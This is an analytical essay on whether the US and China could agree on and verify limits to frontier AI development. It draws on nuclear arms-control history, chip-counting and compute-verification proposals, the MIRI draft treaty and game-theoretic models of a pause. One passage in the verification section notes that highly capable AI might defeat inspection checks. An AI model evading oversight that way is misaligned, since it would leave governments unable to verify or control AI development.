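McGuire notes that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other's nuclear weapons programmes, and concludes that the United States should not help China develop advanced AI. But the United States did try to help the Soviet Union make its nuclear weapons safer.

In the early 1960s American engineers developed the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to have something similar, because a stolen or misused Soviet weapon could start a war. In December 1962 a Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, described the locks in public, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them.

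Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University and one of Siddiqui's co-authors, asks in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) why such help sometimes works and sometimes fails. He compares American dealings with the Soviet Union (later Russia), China and Pakistan, and finds that the type of technology matters a great deal. A simple idea, such as putting a coded lock on a bomb, can be shared in a speech. A complex system requires know-how that engineers can't fully write down, so they have to work together, and every meeting could reveal something about the weapon itself. Ding finds that this kind of sharing depends on scientists who have built trust through long contact.

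American and Russian weapons laboratories developed contacts with each other after the Cold War. Chinese and American laboratories began similar contacts in the 1990s, but accusations of Chinese nuclear espionage ended the programme. The United States did not give China its more advanced nuclear weapon locks. After 2001 it helped Pakistan guard its arsenal but withheld the locks there too, and Pakistani officers worried that American equipment might contain a hidden off switch.

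Offers to help a rival secure its weapons are fairly good evidence of shared-risk motives, since the donor gives away something useful. Refusals are harder to interpret. A government may refuse because it doesn't care about accidents, or because a rival with secure weapons could spread them out and keep them readier for war. This problem is greater with AI, which is why Sheehan's test weighs safety gains against capability gains.

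Contacts between rival states can also depend on politics that have little to do with safety. The United States and China opened a centre for nuclear security training outside Beijing in 2016. By 2026, strategic competition had derailed official engagement on the subject, according to NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers. NTI held an unofficial dialogue with Chinese partners at the centre that July, one of several since 2018. Thorpe, writing for NTI, says the experts still find plenty to agree on. Official talks faltered even though guarding nuclear material against thieves is about as clear a shared interest as two rivals can have.

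### China joins the treaties

China denounced the 1963 test ban as a fraud meant to protect the existing nuclear powers' monopoly. The suspicion had some basis, since Kennedy had told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to explore with Khrushchev ways to limit or prevent China's nuclear development. China tested its own bomb the next year and stayed out of most arms control until the 1980s, when it began joining a series of treaties.

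| Treaty | What China did | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Refused in 1963 and never joined | Nothing, though it stopped atmospheric tests after 1980 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Joined in 1984 | Biological weapons, without inspection |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Joined in 1992 | The right to help others get the bomb; it kept its own |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signed in 1993, ratified in 1997 | Chemical weapons, with international inspection |
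| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Signed in 1996, has not ratified | All nuclear tests |

American officials often describe China as uninterested in limiting its own arms. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) collects examples from both parties. Frank Klotz, a senior nuclear official under President Barack Obama, said China did not seem the least bit interested in formal talks on limiting its nuclear weapons. Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, accused China of free-riding.

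Klotz's remark is correct about the size of China's arsenal, which China has never agreed to cap. But the broader claim that Beijing rejects all constraints is inconsistent with the table. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a particularly strong counterexample, since China let foreign inspectors into its chemical plants.

#### The end of Chinese testing

Of these commitments, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty probably required China to give up the most. China had carried out about 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban would leave China with much less data than the United States for designing new warheads.

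*China and the CTBT Negotiations*, an account published by a Stanford research centre, describes the talks as the first important international negotiations in which China had great influence as a nuclear power. According to the account, Beijing announced a halt to testing near the end of the talks to convince others that it would sign in 1996 as planned, and to show that it meant to adapt to a worldwide trend towards cooperation. The account is sympathetic to China but acknowledges that the country was the last of the five recognised nuclear powers to stop testing.

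China kept testing nuclear weapons during the test ban negotiations, after the other four recognized nuclear-weapon states had announced halts at various times. Its last test came in July 1996, two months before it signed the treaty. The delay reduced what China gave up by signing, and it may have stopped only once it had most of what it needed. Still, it gave up the option of testing later designs. Medeiros (2001), in *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus*, counts US–China cooperation on the test ban among the achievements of arms control between the two countries. Neither has ratified the treaty, and it is not in force.

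#### New aims or new tactics?

In *Learning Versus Adaptation* (1996), the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked why China's arms control policy had changed. He distinguished learning, in which a government changes its basic aims or its beliefs about how the world works, from adaptation, in which it pursues the same aims with new tactics because circumstances have changed. A state that adapts may sign a treaty to avoid criticism, and may abandon it when the criticism stops.

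In 1996 Johnston leaned towards explaining China's arms control policy as adaptation, meaning a change in tactics without a change in its underlying views of security. China had mostly joined agreements that required it to give up little, and many of its strategists still thought of security as a contest for power. But he also saw a growing group of Chinese arms control specialists who met foreigners regularly and could bring new ideas to the government.

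He later gave more weight to those meetings. Johnston (2007), in *Social States*, studied Chinese diplomats in four international forums between 1980 and 2000, including the test-ban negotiations. He examined three ways in which taking part might have changed their behaviour:

- **Mimicking:** newcomers copy what other delegations do because they don't yet know how the forum works.
- **Social influence:** diplomats want praise from other countries and want to avoid being shamed, even if their private views stay the same.
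- **Persuasion:** diplomats change their minds.

Johnston concludes that Chinese officials accepted more limits on their own country because of these contacts. Ambrosetti (2009), in a French review of the book, points out that this explanation assumes joining the treaties brought China no gain in relative power, which is Johnston's own judgement. If the treaties helped China to trade, or calmed its neighbours while it grew stronger, adaptation would be enough to explain why it joined.

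If Johnston is right about the test ban, a wish for standing helped lead China to accept a real constraint. This complicates the influence reading of the AI talks, which predicts that a state seeking standing will prefer promises that no one verifies. But China accepted the constraint in a forum with dozens of countries watching, and a closed meeting between American and Chinese officials has a much smaller audience.

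Other evidence suggests that the older outlook survived. A War on the Rocks article covering a decade of Chinese assessments finds that Chinese strategists mostly still see arms control in terms of power. In *Keeping Pace with the Times*, Wu (2025) describes a Chinese tradition of arms control that protects military modernisation, puts new capabilities ahead of reassurance and keeps a great deal secret. He attributes this tradition to China's relative weakness and argues that it faces new difficulties as China's nuclear forces grow. If weakness is the cause, a stronger China might have less need for secrecy, though the tradition could also persist.

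#### Compliance and suspended talks

McGuire says China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments. The best-known dispute began three years after China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, when a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, parts for machines that enrich uranium. The US government did not impose sanctions, saying it had no evidence that the Chinese leadership had approved the sale. In May 1996 China promised not to help nuclear facilities that international inspectors could not visit, and it issued its first detailed rules on nuclear exports the following year.

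Some of the early trouble may therefore have arisen because the Chinese government didn't control its own companies. This is a weaker excuse for the missile sales, which continued through several rounds of American sanctions and Chinese promises. In 2020 the US State Department said activity at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, raised concerns about whether China was keeping to the American standard, which rules out nuclear explosions of any size. China denied wrongdoing. Very small explosions are hard to detect from abroad, and inspectors can't demand access because the test ban treaty isn't in force.

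Beijing has also stopped arms control talks or withdrawn from them to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. In 1992, after Washington agreed to sell fighter aircraft to Taiwan, China stopped attending talks among the five permanent members of the Security Council on arms sales to the Middle East. In November 2023 Chinese and American officials held their first nuclear arms control talks in almost five years. Sun Xiaobo led the Chinese delegation, and later led the Chinese side in the AI dialogue with Britain. On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry suspended the nuclear talks because of continued American arms sales to Taiwan.

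This supports McGuire's view that Beijing treats dialogue as something it grants or withholds. The United States has done the same, for example when it postponed the start of SALT after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. The 2024 suspension didn't prevent Xi from joining Biden's pledge on nuclear decisions four months later. A quarrel over Taiwan could probably interrupt the AI dialogue too, whatever either government thinks about the dangers of AI.

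### The selection problem

States tend to sign treaties that they can easily keep, so high compliance may not show that a treaty changed what they do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate this with a school board member who is checking whether budget cuts have hurt music lessons. She finds that orchestras in two districts make equally few mistakes at concerts and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces.

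Some scholars had found that states usually comply with treaties, even when nobody punishes violations. They blamed most violations on vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and recommended assistance and transparency over punishment. Downs and his co-authors replied that most treaties need little enforcement because they are easy to comply with.

They measure this by a treaty's depth, which is how far the treaty makes a state depart from what it would have done otherwise. Nobody can observe what the state would have done, so they suggest estimating it from what the state was doing when it signed or by assuming that earlier trends would have continued.

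A trade example shows why deeper agreements are harder to sustain. Two countries with tariffs of 100 percent agree to cut them equally, and each can punish cheating by raising its tariffs again. Sustaining a cut of 5 percent requires only two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. If future gains are discounted at 5 percent per period, even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The RAND team's model of a repeated AI race relies on the same threat of permanent retaliation.

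By this measure, the SALT agreements of the 1970s were shallow, because both governments could keep them and still build most of what they had planned. SALT I froze American land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. It allowed both sides more submarine missiles and did little to restrict more advanced ones. SALT II, signed in 1979, required some cuts in launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

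Later treaties made deeper cuts. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, cut the missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 percent and their warheads by about 40 percent. Downs and colleagues are unsure how to count it, because the Soviet Union was falling apart and might have cut its forces anyway. They raise a similar doubt about the Montreal Protocol, an environmental success covering chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because most of the reductions came before states had ratified it.

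Violations may reveal more than compliance, because they tend to occur where a treaty's terms are difficult to meet. Several signatories broke the limits on warships set by the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons each, above the 33,000-ton limit for such ships. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by about 20 percent. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about. Greater openness would have helped only if governments had been prepared to act on the violations it revealed.

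States tend to sign arms control treaties that ask little of them, so most of their signatures are weak evidence of motive. The Antarctic Treaty covered a continent with no missiles to remove, the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty let testing continue underground, and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of the five states that it allows to keep nuclear weapons. States may have wanted to reduce shared dangers each time, but they didn't need to want it much to sign. China's decision to stop nuclear testing is better evidence of that motive because China gave up something it was still using.

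An AI agreement would raise the same difficulty. If Beijing and Washington agreed not to publish the weights of models with dangerous cyber abilities, and the leading Chinese companies had already decided not to publish them, Beijing's compliance would reveal little about its motives. The companies' release plans from before the agreement would be better evidence than its text.

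## Limits that distrustful rivals could verify

Under the 1963 test ban, each side could watch for forbidden explosions from outside the other's territory. Training an AI model is easier to hide because it happens indoors, on chips that also do other work. An engineer can then copy the finished model onto a few drives. Whether rivals could check an agreement therefore depends on what it limits.

### What a limit could cover

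An agreement could cover the number and location of AI chips, the compute used to train a model, or the testing of models before release. It could also pause all frontier development.

| Limit | How a rival could check it | In use in 2026 | At an early stage | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Counts, registers, cameras, sales records | Export licences and company reports to their own government | Chips that report where they are | Foreign inspectors in data centres |
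| Compute used in training | Records of training runs, partly repeated by inspectors | Cloud providers' basic monitoring of customers | Published designs for recording equipment | A data centre built to be fully verifiable |
| Testing before release | Audits and government tests | Limited audits, and tests by a country's own officials | Audits that rely less on the company's word | Audits that could rule out deception |
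| A pause | All of the above, plus proof that idle chips stay off | Nothing between states | Nothing beyond the methods above | Joint monitoring of every large group of chips |

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount, use and location of compute, the origin of training data, and compliance with testing rules as possible to check now or soon. But no two rival governments check any of these on each other's territory.

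#### Counting chips

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). They would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

Tracking AI chips would resemble the system for nuclear material. States without nuclear weapons declare how much material they have and where it is, and inspectors then measure it, check the layout of buildings and monitor the sites, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals for this work (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). Chips are harder to trace in one respect, because a chip that has been removed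 leaves behind nothing like the particles from uranium enrichment, which inspectors can pick up with a cloth.

Chips could also report their own location. The White House took up this idea in its 2025 AI Action Plan as a way to reduce smuggling, according to *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan*. Scher and his co-authors think owners could probably get around such features on current chips, for example by refusing software updates. Beijing would also have reason to distrust a tracking device designed in the United States.

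Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for them with satellite and infrared images, suppliers' documents, social media posts and inspections of suspicious sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that governments would reliably find secret data centres, and recommends tracking chips from the factory instead. That is feasible for new chips because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need.

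Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. McGuire's figures suggest that China makes few of its own AI chips, so foreign sellers should have records of most of the rest. But he says that Chinese buyers smuggle chips, and sales records would be little help in tracing those. As Chinese factories improve, inspectors would need access to them too.

#### Checking what the chips do

The same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers, so inspectors need some record of the work to tell the difference.

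*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to do this without either country trusting the other's chips:

1. Simple devices on the network cables record the data going in and out of a group of chips.
2. The operator immediately hands over a digital fingerprint of each record, so it can't change the record later without the inspectors noticing.
3. Inspectors pick some records at random.
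4. Other computers, in a room with no outside connection, repeat that work and compare the results.

Random sampling keeps inspections manageable. If 1 percent of the records are false and inspectors check 300 records, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. But they would not learn anything about a data centre they didn't know existed.

Data centres that train one model together are also awkward to monitor because so much data passes between them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute* concedes, in a reply to a reader, that the links between data centres would be hard to secure, but expects future data centres to be big enough not to need them.

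This kind of verification is still only a design. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years of serious effort. One of its schemes requires companies to install special-purpose checking hardware. In 2026 IFP, an American think tank, was still recommending that the United States build a fully verifiable data centre, so that effort may not have begun.

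#### Auditing tests

A rival would find it hard to check thoroughly whether a state had kept a promise to test models before release, though this sounds like the mildest limit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*, ranging from the first, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the fourth, where they can rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues put the best practice as of January 2026 at the first level and say the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

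A government worried about a hostile rival would want something close to the fourth level, because a company could show auditors one model and use another. The government can test the rival's open-weight models itself, as CAISI did with Chinese ones, but only after the developer releases them.

#### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Both governments already spy on each other and don't need an agreement to do so. IFP still recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute on their own, which suggests it thinks their current methods are inadequate.

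Some of the best evidence of cheating may come from people who took part in it. EU law already protects people who report violations of the AI Act, and an international agreement could also offer whistleblowers asylum. But a Chinese or American engineer who reported a secret military project would still be taking an enormous risk. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only years after it had grown into a vast industry.

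### The MIRI draft

In November 2025, Scher and his co-authors at MIRI published the text of a possible treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and a version appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. The text is useful because it gives numbers, but no government has adopted it, and Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

The main limits concern the size of a training run, in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a chip performs:

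| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, as further training of an existing model | Banned |

These limits are strict enough that they would have banned the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the threshold. For any training run in the middle band, the developer would have to hand over its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would be at the site, and both would have to approve the run in writing before it started.

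The draft would also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. This limit is about 2 percent of the computing power that triggers the American chip rule of November 2026. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these chips, with serial numbers where possible, and would update the register every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any.

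Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ in 12 days. This matters because Scher and colleagues think it gets harder to find a data centre as it gets smaller:

- With more than 100,000 H100s, its size and power consumption give it away.
- With about 10,000, intelligence agencies can probably find it.
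- With 1,000, they are unsure.
- With fewer than 100, finding it may be quite difficult.

A training run on 1,000 hidden chips could therefore break the draft's main rule in under two weeks, and inspectors might never find the chips. This would be less dangerous than it sounds, because models trained with runs of that size already exist. A run a hundred times larger would take more than three years on the same chips.

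Better training methods would change that. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year. After three years, a hidden data centre could do what once took one 27 times its size. The draft therefore bans research that makes general AI more capable or trainable with less computing power, and this ban is probably the hardest part to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers, track who employs them and place auditors in some organisations. The top AI companies have perhaps 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to track, but a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed.

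#### Who can order an inspection

Under the draft, a country that suspects another of cheating can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. The inspected country must let the team in within 24 hours and can face up to 20 visits a year. Both countries must approve the inspectors.

But the inspection also needs the consent of every member of an executive council, which at first would consist of the United States and China, the two states that most distrust each other. Either could therefore block an inspection of itself, which is when it would most want a veto. The other would at least learn something from the refusal, and both would keep their own intelligence services. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it.

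### "Impossible to verify"

Rivals could verify some limits on AI development. If two countries agreed not to publish the weights of models with dangerous abilities, any violation would be public. An agreement not to build data centres above 100,000 chips would also be fairly easy to check, from satellite images and power use. McGuire writes that even if China agreed to limits on its AI development, "any agreement would be impossible to verify", but he does not explain why, and the claim is wrong for at least these two agreements.

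His claim is much stronger for the limits that would stop China from catching up, which matter most to him. In 2026 neither government could confirm that the other was keeping to a cap on training compute. Most of the necessary equipment has been proposed but not built, no foreign inspectors visit data centres, and nobody knows how many unrecorded chips there are. Many of those who think these problems can be solved either study verification or want a treaty, so they may be too hopeful.

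McGuire's own plan, though, seems to depend on the United States one day being able to detect violations. He expects that if the United States had a much larger lead, China would comply with an agreement because it would "fear detection and reprisal" by Washington, which better American models would make possible. So he may have meant only that no agreement is verifiable now.

Better AI could help inspectors, for instance by searching satellite images, but it could also help states cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that highly capable AI may be able to defeat the checks. Scher and his co-authors add that once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have the harder job of watching how people use it as well as whether they train a new one. Both points favour starting early, before anyone is sure that an agreement is necessary.

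### What inspectors would learn

A government that intends to comply with an arms control agreement may still refuse inspectors. In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain that inspectors have to see enough to know that a state is complying, but what they see may also help its rival attack or overtake it. If the least inspection that would reassure the rival is more than the state can safely allow, they can't reach an agreement, even when both would be better off with one and neither intends to cheat. Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on the great powers between the world wars, the Cold War and Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War.

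In AI, the problem differs for each side. An American company would worry that inspectors might learn how it trains its models and pass this on to Chinese developers. China might worry about revealing how few advanced chips it has, or where it got them. The register would also give each side a list of targets in the other's territory. The MIRI draft presents this as an advantage, because governments could more easily disable chips in a few known places if a country broke the agreement. Chinese military leaders would probably oppose the register for that reason, and American ones might too.

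Some proposed methods limit what inspectors learn. Devices outside a building can measure its power use and heat without revealing the code. In the sealed-room design, inspectors could learn whether a record was true without taking the data away. The MIRI draft bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices, and allows less physical access at sensitive facilities in exchange for more automatic monitoring.

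Military data centres remain the hardest sites to verify. They are the obvious places for a secret project, and governments have the best reasons to keep inspectors out of them. Better technology could reduce the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe, but a state that fears an attack on its data centres will object to revealing their locations, however discreet the inspectors are.

### How motive sets the standard of proof

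How good do inspections have to be? That depends on how much the rival would gain by cheating.

In the game introduced earlier, each state gets 4 if both limit AI development and 2 if both race. Suppose they agree to limit it. Let T be what a state gets if it races undetected while the other holds back. If the other finds out in time, it races too, and both get 2. Let q be the chance of timely detection. A cheat can then expect

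(1 − q)T + 2q

Keeping the agreement is worth 4, so it pays at least as well as cheating when

q ≥ (T − 4) / (T − 2)

| Value of racing undetected (T) | Chance of timely detection needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | None |
| 5 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 3/4 |

A government that mainly fears accidents probably has a low T, because a secret race would expose it to accidents too. If its T were 3, it would prefer to keep the agreement even if nobody were watching. A government that wants to dominate its rival, and thinks advanced AI would let it, might have a T of 10. It would then cheat unless it thought the chance of being caught was at least three in four.

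Nobody can observe T, so each government has to guess the other's. An American official who shares McGuire's view of Beijing will demand a much higher detection rate than one who shares Xiao's, so the two could agree with the same report on inspection technology and still disagree about whether to sign.

A wrong guess about T can leave a state worse off than having no agreement. Suppose Washington assumes that China's T is 5 and accepts inspections that catch cheating one time in three. If China's T is really 10, China can expect about 7.3 from cheating, so it cheats. Washington then gets 0 if it misses the cheating and 2 if it catches it, or about 0.7 on average, which is less than it would get from an open race. Beijing runs the same risk if it underestimates what Washington would gain from cheating.

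Harsher consequences can partly make up for weak inspections. If a state with a T of 10 got 0 instead of 2 when caught cheating, perhaps because other countries imposed sanctions, a 60 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

Inspections are still useful between two states that both have a T of 3, because they can make each confident enough that the other will hold back. Neither is tempted to cheat, but in the original game each would hold back only if it thought the other was at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

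People also judge a proposal by its proposer's motives. When Anthropic called for a slowdown or temporary pause in June 2026, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days earlier. Inspections that applied equally to American companies would ease suspicion about Anthropic's motives more than another statement from the company would.

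### How long a pause could hold

The most detailed plan for a pause is *Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's creators, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

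Each side would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips, and companies could train models only in audited data centres. Under the rules described in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. The plan would not stop people from using AI. Even with the slowdown, only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

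Gan used a model to test whether a pause of this kind could last. The model concerns breakout, a secret advance by a country that had agreed to hold back. The other country must detect the advance and respond before it becomes decisive. The time it has to do so is called the response window.

#### The shrinking window

The model starts with a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning what the leader has already discovered. The leader's discoveries at first supply 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn from it and must rely on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

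If both countries stop making their models more capable but keep buying chips, the gap between their models stays the same while compute doubles every six months. The longer this pause lasts, the faster the follower could catch up by cheating. A secret programme started 12 months into the pause would catch up in 8.61 months, and one started after 24 months would need only 5.74 months.

Gan then assigns payoffs to each country: 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a successful breakout, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. With these payoffs, the detection formula above gives a required chance of detection of (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent.

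Inspectors need a 32 percent chance of detecting a secret programme within the response window. If the window is 12 months, detection can take 31 months on average, but if it is 5.74 months, the average can be no more than 15 months. Faster monitoring costs more, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Average wait for a finding (months) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
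|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. The break-even point is a window of 6.89 months, and the follower's catch-up time reaches that length at month 18.9. By then, neither country has cheated and the visible gap between them hasn't changed.

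#### What moves the date

Gan varies the assumptions, and some make a large difference:

- **Cost of monitoring:** If it halves, cooperation can last until month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month pause in the example. If it doubles, cooperation can't start.
- **Speed of response:** If a country needs one month to restart its own programme, the date falls to month 14.8. With two months, it falls to 10.9.
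- **Safety research:** If the agreement also makes the follower match the leader's safety research, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable. It can then last until month 25.5.
- **Chip growth:** If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the date falls to month 10.9.
- **Equal compute:** A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the basic cost an agreement can't start. It can if monitoring costs half as much.

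The chip-growth result supports a clause in the MIRI draft that would let the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, because slower growth would leave more time to respond to a breakout. The equal-compute result means that a pause may be harder to reach with a follower that catches up in chips, even if the follower feels more secure. Whether Washington should try to widen its lead first is a separate question, since trying could also change what Beijing wants.

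The leader can cheat too. In the main example, the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond to a secret American-style breakout. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the date moves forward to month 12.4.

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in the main example. The plan may also make the problem worse by making AI research transparent. This is meant to stop either side from hiding a breakthrough, but a follower could use published methods to catch up faster. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which knowledge spreads lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so a faster spread would presumably shorten it.

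#### Too frightened to respond

The leader's threat to restart has to be believable to the follower. Gan's main example assumes a 40 percent risk of catastrophe if both countries race. When Gan instead uses the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, an open race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower get ahead than join a race that would probably kill everyone. The follower knows this, so inspections can't deter it. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and an agreement becomes possible between months 6.1 and 10.4.

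Shared fear is therefore not always enough to sustain a pause, because the fear that leads a government to want a pause may also make it unwilling to respond by racing if its rival breaks the agreement. Sanctions or sabotage might be more believable threats, but the model doesn't include them.

#### How much weight the dates can bear

The dates come from one working paper, and Gan describes its calibration as illustrative. Several inputs, including the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, are the AI Futures Project's own judgements. No evidence guides the payoffs the model assigns to survival and control. With other payoffs, the 18.9 months could easily be 10 or 30.

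The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that breaks out at the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule, passes the follower and reaches the final level of AI first. A government that cared only about who finished first would have less reason to cheat than the model implies.

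Most importantly, the cost of monitoring counts only resources and leaves out the security risk that Coe and Vaynman describe. If each new inspection also revealed something a rival could use, both countries would accept less monitoring than their resources allow, and cooperation would end sooner or never begin. The dates are less reliable than the general result, which is that inspections good enough at the start of a pause will not stay good enough if chips keep accumulating.

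The two governments would therefore have to keep revising the terms. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no actual decision procedures. The MIRI draft has them, but they require Washington and Beijing to agree each time.

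## Pressure or reassurance as a way to agreement

Inspections could deter a rival from cheating, but in 2026 they are not good enough to enforce a cap on AI development. A government that wants a cap could instead try to change what its rival wants or thinks it can get. McGuire would use pressure to do this and Xiao would use reassurance, while Sheehan would focus on work that needs neither.

### McGuire's three options

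McGuire sees three ways for Washington to make China negotiate seriously:

- loosen export controls, let China catch up, and hope that it keeps its promises and doesn't turn its new abilities against the United States
- apply "maximum pressure" by closing every loophole in the controls and widening the American lead, while holding talks about safety alone
- leave policy as it is and wait for an AI version of the Cuban missile crisis to change Beijing's priorities

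McGuire prefers pressure. He thinks China refuses limits because it believes it can catch up and doesn't fear punishment for cheating. If the gap were wide and growing, and China saw American models as a grave threat, he expects it would want a deal even if the deal constrained those models only modestly. China would have little bargaining power, and fear of detection and reprisal would keep it from cheating. He thinks much tighter controls could extend the American lead from 8 months to 18 or 24.

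He rejects waiting because it relies on a disaster. The incidents of 2026 may show that smaller scares are enough to prompt more limited steps. A bigger scare could also backfire if one government mistook the other's accident for an attack.

### Would a wider gap make China willing?

An example with invented numbers shows how pressure is meant to work. Suppose an agreement is worth 4 to China, catching up is worth 10, and racing but staying behind is worth 1. If China's chance of catching up is s, racing has an expected value of 10s + (1 − s), or 1 + 9s. China should prefer the agreement if s is below one-third, so pressure could work by pushing s below that level.

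But pressure can also make the agreement worth less to China. A deal that froze China 24 months behind a rival that had spent years holding it back might be worth only 2, and s would have to fall below one-ninth. McGuire could answer that pressure would also make staying behind more frightening. If staying behind were worth 0, the threshold would rise again, to one-fifth. Whether pressure helps therefore depends on which of these values it changes most, and McGuire discusses only some of them.

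Past behaviour doesn't settle whether pressure or reassurance leads to agreement. The Soviet Union signed the 1963 test ban when it was weaker than the United States, but it agreed to limit its missiles only once it had nearly matched the American arsenal. Chinese military writers have advised building up strength before negotiating. Drexel suggests that China might push for strict rules if it couldn't keep pace, which gives McGuire some support.

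The November chip rule was a small test of pressure. In Shenzhen three days later, Xi still pledged more cooperation on AI, and chips did not appear in the Chinese readout, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The new pressure evidently didn't drive Beijing away from cooperation. It also didn't produce a public Chinese offer to limit AI development, though three days is far too short to expect one.

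### Would Washington limit itself?

McGuire's plan gives China a reason to sign because the agreement would also constrain American AI. A longer lead would make those constraints easier for Washington to accept. Giving up six months would leave the United States 18 months ahead if it started with a 24-month lead, but only two months ahead if it started with an eight-month lead.

But a country so far ahead would also need an agreement less. If it feared its own models, it could slow down without asking China. It would still have some reason to bargain, because a Chinese model that could help terrorists build a biological weapon would be dangerous even if it arrived two years after the American one.

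Recent American statements give this premise little support. The Straits Times reports that after Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official who sees the lead as a defence will be reluctant to trade any of it away. Trump has accepted only moderate regulation, and McGuire himself hopes that a wider lead would let Washington write the rules, which is quite different from mutual restraint.

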